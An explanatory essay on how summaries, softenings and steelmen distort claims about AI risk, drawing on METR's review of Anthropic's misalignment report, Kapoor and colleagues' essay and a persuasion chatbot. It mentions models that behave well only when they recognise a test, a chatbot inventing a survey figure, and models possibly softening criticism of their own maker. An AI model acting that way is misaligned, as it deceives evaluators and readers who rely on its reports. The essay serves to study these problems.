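In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the dangers of its own AI models. It rated the risk from misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, as low. METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities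 were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The table shows invented rewrites of this verdict. Each request produces one version that leans towards reassurance and one that leans towards alarm.

| Request | Towards reassurance | Towards alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soften | METR shares Anthropic's view that the risk was low, and suggests ways to make the report even more thorough. | It's possible that the risk was low, though METR has some concerns about misalignment in Anthropic's models. |
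| Simplify | Independent experts agree that Anthropic's models are low-risk. | Independent experts say Anthropic hasn't ruled out that its AI is misaligned. |
| Steelman | The risk was low because the models weren't able to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic's monitoring would have caught any attempt. | The risk was low only because the models were weak. They are quickly getting stronger, so a catastrophe is likely unless Anthropic finds better safeguards. |

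The softened versions show that hedging a claim about safety can make it more alarming. The modest-sounding "It's possible that the risk was low" presents low risk as only a possibility, when the original gave it as a best guess. The reassuring version instead softens the criticism, turning "far from adequate" into a helpful suggestion.

The alarming simplification follows fairly closely from the original, but the original doesn't follow from it because it omits the finding of low risk. Neither the reassuring simplification nor the original follows from the other, because the simplification uses the word "are". METR's verdict was about models as of July 2026, while the simplification would also cover whatever Anthropic releases next.

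The reviewers probably wouldn't sign any of the six. They might well believe the forecast in the alarming steelman, but their review didn't establish it. METR also tries to explain the risks without persuading anyone of a particular view, so it may not want a more persuasive version at all.

The reassuring steelman misrepresents how vulnerable METR's verdict is to objections. If a critic showed that the models were more capable than METR thought, this would seriously weaken METR's verdict, which depends mainly on the models' limited capabilities. It would weaken the steelman less, because the steelman also relies on monitoring. Yet METR had specifically declined to give safeguards as the main reason for its verdict.

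*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter post (Mowshowitz, 2026), summarizes the verdict in its table of contents as "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading does well to keep both halves of the verdict in ten words, but it leaves out the reason, and "affirms" sounds more certain than a best guess. The order also matters, because readers would probably have guessed that METR was more worried if the heading had ended with the questions about methodology.

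A rewriter can change how a verdict sounds just as easily by choosing which background facts to include. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's implications for cybersecurity, notes that Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Mentioning the rise makes the same rating sound worse. Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. A short version that includes only one of these facts could suggest either censorship or complete independence, depending on which it includes.

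A summary could also merge this review with a later one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. For that review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. The October reviewers had only the internal report and called their work "relatively lightweight". A summary that said "METR has twice confirmed that the risk is low" would hide the possible warning and the difference in evidence. "METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold" would be true but leave out METR's finding that catastrophic risk was low.

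### Four weak claims and one strong one

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, is even harder to shorten, because its overall conclusions depend on many claims made with different degrees of confidence. It concludes that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and supports this with four weaker claims. Experience with earlier models and the company's assessment of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely", and the report also considers it "somewhat unlikely" that the actual training produced unknown pervasive misalignment.

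A simplified version of the report could quote its top claim and sound reassuring, or say that Anthropic considers hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Both phrases are in the report, and an example shows how they fit together. Suppose someone starts with 1 to 1 odds of misalignment, and each of the four lines of evidence, taken alone, would cut those odds to 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. If the four are independent, together they cut the odds to (1/3)⁴, or 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. Four lines of evidence that each make misalignment "somewhat unlikely" can therefore make it "very unlikely" when combined.

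But if all four lines of evidence could fail for the same reason, the probability might stay close to 25%. One possible reason is that a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and the report lists among its limitations that this may be more common than the company believes. So the most important thing for a short version to keep is whether the four claims are really independent, which is exactly the kind of inference that tends to disappear when a model merges premises. (The numbers here are invented, and the report's verbal grades don't correspond to exact probabilities.)

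### A position that doesn't fit on one line

The second statement is harder to place on either side. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation and described its worldview. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research (recursive self-improvement), but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but the pace of social change to depend more on people and organisations than on those capabilities. They also want a broad set of defences against AI risks, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

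These rewrites are invented too:

| Request | Towards reassurance | Towards alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soften | It may be worth keeping an eye on AI that does AI research, but our institutions will probably give us time to adjust. | You're right to fear that AI could improve itself beyond our control, and we take that very seriously. Institutions may slow it down a little. |
| Simplify | AI will change society only as fast as we let it. | Even leading sceptics now take self-improving AI seriously. |
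| Steelman | AI agents can't yet do open-ended research, so forecasts of runaway progress are wrong and society has decades to prepare. | AI may soon automate its own development, while institutions take years to change. Governments must therefore slow AI down until institutions catch up. |

The alarming simplification is close to literally true, but the word "now" suggests that the sceptics have come round. Kapoor and colleagues say they take recursive self-improvement seriously because their own model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it. They want to test those forecasts and get early warning if their own model is wrong. The simplification keeps the word "seriously" but makes it sound as if they now accept the forecasts.

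The reassuring steelman starts from a real premise. In the organisation's first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced, and the essay describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks with easily checked answers. But the organisation plans to repeat the tests as models improve, and the essay never says that society has decades.

Kapoor and colleagues might accept both premises of the alarming steelman. They argue that slow organisations delay AI's effects, whereas in the steelman this slowness leaves society unprepared. They agree that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but they criticise people who treat slowing AI's capabilities as the main way to stay safe. A model could therefore build the opposing argument almost entirely from their claims, and a reader who recognised those claims might assume that Kapoor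 and colleagues also shared the conclusion.

Software that scores stance on a single scale would be a poor check here. The essay uses a chart with two axes, one for how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society (x) and one for how seriously they take the bottlenecks that limit its effects (y). Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, and a classifier combines them into one score for expecting rapid upheaval, (x + 1 − y)/2. Someone who expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle might be at x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, and would score 0.9. A defender of the status quo, at x = 0.1 and y = 0.9, would score 0.1. Kapoor and colleagues, who take both seriously, would score 0.5 with 0.9 on each axis, but so would someone who takes neither seriously, with 0.1 on each. A rewrite could turn one of these last two positions into the other and the classifier would report no drift. Asking human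 readers a separate question for each axis would reveal the change.

### What happens to the position in practice

Less than two weeks after the essay came out, Neely (2026), who writes for organisations about AI strategy, restated it in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*. The restatement keeps the central idea and the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. It leaves out recursive self-improvement and resilience, and names only two of the essay's three authors.

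One of Neely's changes would be hard to spot without the original. Neely describes a debate between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat institutions as fixed and try to slow the technology down. Kapoor and colleagues put some of the industry's strongest critics, those who focus on slowing AI's capabilities, in the first camp, because these critics also expect superintelligence to overwhelm everything else. In their essay, the second camp mostly works on limiting how people adopt AI. A campaigner for a pause who read only Neely's version would misunderstand what the essay says about them.

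Neely may have written all of the short version without an AI model, and its omissions suit business readers. It is still a useful example of how a competent summary can leave out parts of a position.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the three authors, had already seen their views change as other people repeated them. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, says near the start that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact", and gives electricity and the internet as other normal technologies. By September they were correcting misunderstandings in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025), which begins with a section called "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable". The original essay included this qualification in its text but not in its title.

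The guide also explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between the view it presents and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. A model asked to make the dispute less heated may therefore produce a polite compromise that nobody believes.

### Prizes for persuasion

People who worry about AI risk have argued for years about how far to go in making their case persuasive. In 2022, the AI Safety Arguments Competition offered prizes for persuasive arguments about AI risk. A critic on LessWrong objected that this encouraged terrible habits of reasoning, and suggested rewarding fast, memorable communication instead. The critic thought the contest might still be worth running, but wanted people to face a few complaints whenever they did something like this.

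According to a reply defending the contest, it is unclear how judges could grade "fast, effective communication", whereas persuasion is easy to measure by showing people an argument and seeing how much more seriously they take AI risk on a five-point scale. That is a fair practical point, but as with campaigners' message tests, the winner might be the most frightening entry.

Another commenter made a better proposal, which was to give readers of each entry a multiple-choice version of the Ideological Turing Test, asking what someone concerned about AI would say. An entry would win if readers could then use the argument, even if they disagreed with it. An alarming entry that conveyed nothing would fail. Because readers who give up early never build any understanding to test, the commenter suggested also rewarding short arguments that make people want to look further. Someone else proposed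 paying for the best arguments against AI risk as well, since sceptics might trust a case more if they could see the strongest replies to it.

LessWrong's moderators eventually moved the contest announcement off the front page, which they reserve for posts that try to explain rather than persuade. They acknowledged that the announcement only asked for persuasion and did not itself try to persuade, and they did not mean the move as a judgment that the contest would do more harm than good.

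### Simplifying badly, and simplifying away

An essay for people who explain AI risk to the public describes three ways that simplified arguments fail. Its author calls these personal opinions and hasn't tested them, but the examples are useful.

One failure is shortening the words without adapting the ideas. The author criticises a summary from Katja Grace and Nathan Young's polls that packs several unfamiliar ideas about machine learning into one step. Another is keeping the wrong information. A campaign poster explained that narrow AI learns chess by playing it, whereas general AI would invent a chess program and use it as a tool. After reading it, the author's partner concluded that general AI is AI that makes chess programs. A third is compressing an argument until it no longer sounds human, as in a summary about an orangutan that controls juice with a stick while humans control the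 orangutan.

Two simplifications of the same argument can differ in how alarming they are. The essay includes two attempts to repair the summary about machine learning, one by the author and one by Claude. The author writes that people often have no idea why an AI behaves as it does, and that the consequences could be catastrophic. Claude writes that developers "don't fully understand" their systems, and that the problems could be "really big and harmful". A reader would probably find the author's version more alarming. The author thought Claude did better on two of the four steps and worse on the other two. This is one example from a 2024 model, and Claude may have been staying closer to the original summary, so it is weak evidence about models in general.

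The author's own fix for the orangutan passage also loses part of the argument. The author replaced the question of whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans with the question of whether chimpanzees are better off because a more intelligent species exists. The change of species is harmless, and the new question is much easier to follow, but it leaves out the act of creation. The argument about AI is a warning to people who are creating something more intelligent than themselves. A reader could accept the point about chimpanzees and still see no reason for anyone to stop building AI.

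To catch such losses, the essay advises writers to imagine asking readers to explain the argument back, and to consider what answer would show that they had understood it. Asking some real readers would be safer.

### A chatbot built to convince people

In 2025, a campaigner released a chatbot that answers people's reasons for doubting that AI will kill everyone. Visitors could rate its replies from 0 to 10, with 10 labelled as having completely changed their mind. The ratings are weak evidence because few people leave one, those who do may be unusual, and some visitors gave a zero because they already agreed. The developer acknowledged these problems and welcomed a suggestion to ask people, before and after they used the chatbot, which events they thought most likely to cause human extinction.

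When someone asked whether the chatbot's method would work equally well for false beliefs, such as that vaccines are dangerous, the developer said that the method depends on being right. The developer explained that the chatbot works because nearly all its conversations are about the actual arguments and what it says is valid. Yet the developer kept the prompt private, fearing that someone could alter it to argue for anything, true or not.

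These two claims are in tension, because if a small change to the prompt would make the chatbot equally persuasive about something false, the validity of its arguments doesn't explain its success. The two claims are compatible only if the altered chatbot would be noticeably less convincing. Another commenter suggested testing this by checking whether models are better or worse at convincing people that AI is *not* a big risk. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, which gives some reason to expect little difference.

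Visitors also found errors. In one conversation, the chatbot attributed a 69% figure and a passage to a survey of researchers, but neither was in the paper. The developer replied that the site warns about invented links, and that the chatbot had said in the same conversation that most machine learning researchers don't consider extinction more likely than not. Both points are relevant, but if someone copied only the figure into a post, its readers would see neither the warning nor the chatbot's other statement.

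Another visitor told the chatbot that building advanced AI was like playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, and that people should stop. The chatbot kept insisting that all six were loaded. They already agreed that people should stop, so they disagreed only about how certain the disaster was. If a model rewrote the visitor's views to match its own, it would turn a probability of about 83% into certainty and commit the visitor to a claim that a single plausible route to survival would refute.

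### Would a model lean when the subject is AI?

A model that edits an argument about AI risk is editing an argument about systems like itself, and perhaps about the company that made it. A bias towards that company's interests would not necessarily favour one side of the debate, because AI companies want people to use their products, and some also warn that AI is dangerous.

Experiments on other subjects can't settle how models rewrite arguments about AI risk. Abdulhai and colleagues interpreted the models' edits of student essays as favouring self-driving cars, but favouring such cars is very different from dismissing the risk of extinction. Even without a bias about AI, a model with a general tendency towards upbeat wording might make "the risk was low mainly because capabilities were limited" sound more optimistic.

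Asking models what they think of AI risk wouldn't be enough either. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models expressed favourable opinions of atheism but tended to make posts about it less favourable when editing them. A useful test would give models a balanced set of real texts about AI risk, ask for ordinary edits, and have readers on both sides of the debate rate the texts before and after editing. It would also need to distinguish alarm about what AI can do from doubt about how quickly it will change society.

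Testing whether models favour their makers requires comparing models from different companies. Suppose researchers write two versions of a criticism of an AI company's safety report, identical except that one names Anthropic and the other OpenAI. They ask a Claude model and a GPT model to soften each version, and readers rate how much harshness each edit removes. If Claude removes 3 points when the target is Anthropic and 2 when it is OpenAI, it appears to favour Anthropic. But if the GPT model does the same, both models are gentler with Anthropic, perhaps because of how people write about it. Subtracting the points removed for the other company from those removed for the model's own maker gives 1 for Claude and −1 for the GPT model, which average zero. If the GPT model instead removed 2 points for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI, both differences would be 1, and each model would be favouring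 its own maker.

Until someone runs such tests, a cautious writer can have a model from a different company do the editing, or at least compare edits from two models. This wouldn't remove a bias that all the models share.

### Who gets to speak, and who seems to be speaking

The best case for rewriting is that it can help more people join the debate about AI risk, which is hard to enter. The reports are long (Anthropic's has 186 pages), the vocabulary is specialised and much of the discussion is in English. Someone who runs clinical trials in Brazil might read Kapoor and colleagues' argument that drug testing could be faster. They may know which delays protect patients and which are just habit, but lack the English to explain it to an audience that judges people by their prose. A model can help them read the essay and answer it. Refusing that help would leave the debate to people who already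 write well in English, many of whom know nothing about clinical trials.

But the help is only useful if the rewrite keeps what they know. If it replaced the particular delays with a paragraph on balancing innovation and safety, they could join the discussion but would have nothing to add to it.

A LessWrong user complained that more and more posts there were clearly AI-written, though not marked as such, and so even-handed that they said nothing. The user had tried getting a model to turn the complaint into a short article, and another user ran the prompt through a large Llama model with an added instruction about style. The resulting article broadened the claim from LessWrong to "online forums" in general and added that AI lacks emotional intelligence, which wasn't part of the complaint. It also included a concession that AI may be useful for data analysis and translation, although the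 complaint had criticized this kind of even-handedness. Some additions were to be expected, since the prompt asked for an article and not an edit.

LessWrong's moderators adopted a policy on AI writing in March 2025 as the site received more AI-written posts. It allowed people to use a model as a writing assistant if they added significant value of their own and vouched for everything in the result. This is a sensible rule for an argument because it makes somebody answerable for each premise. But it depends on authors noticing what the model changed, which may be hardest for people with limited English. They could ask the model to list its changes of meaning in their own language, or post their original text alongside the translation.

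Campaigners face a different temptation, which is to publish more. Some argue that people need to meet an idea many times before they absorb it, and that it is easier to write many pieces for small audiences than a few that reach everyone. Models make it easy to produce many pieces. Others reply that there is already enough writing about AI risk but too little of it is good, so it would be better to distribute a few excellent pieces widely.

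The number of posts also affects what readers can learn from a debate. If ten people independently conclude that a risk is serious, that is some evidence that it is, because they might have noticed different things. If one campaign's prompt produced all ten posts, nine of them add almost nothing, but readers can't tell the two cases apart when every post is equally polished. The same is true of posts saying that the risk is overblown, and one commenter on the chatbot worried that opponents of AI safety have billions of dollars to spend on debating bots. Even without a campaign, people who get their supporting points from the same few models may end up with similar ones, as Kim and colleagues' essays suggest.

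Paraphrasing is less risky when readers can easily consult the original. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at length to a critic of the company, Mowshowitz summarised the reply and printed it in full underneath. He told readers they could skip the full text and rely on the summary. Most readers probably did, but anyone who doubted the summary could check it against the original.
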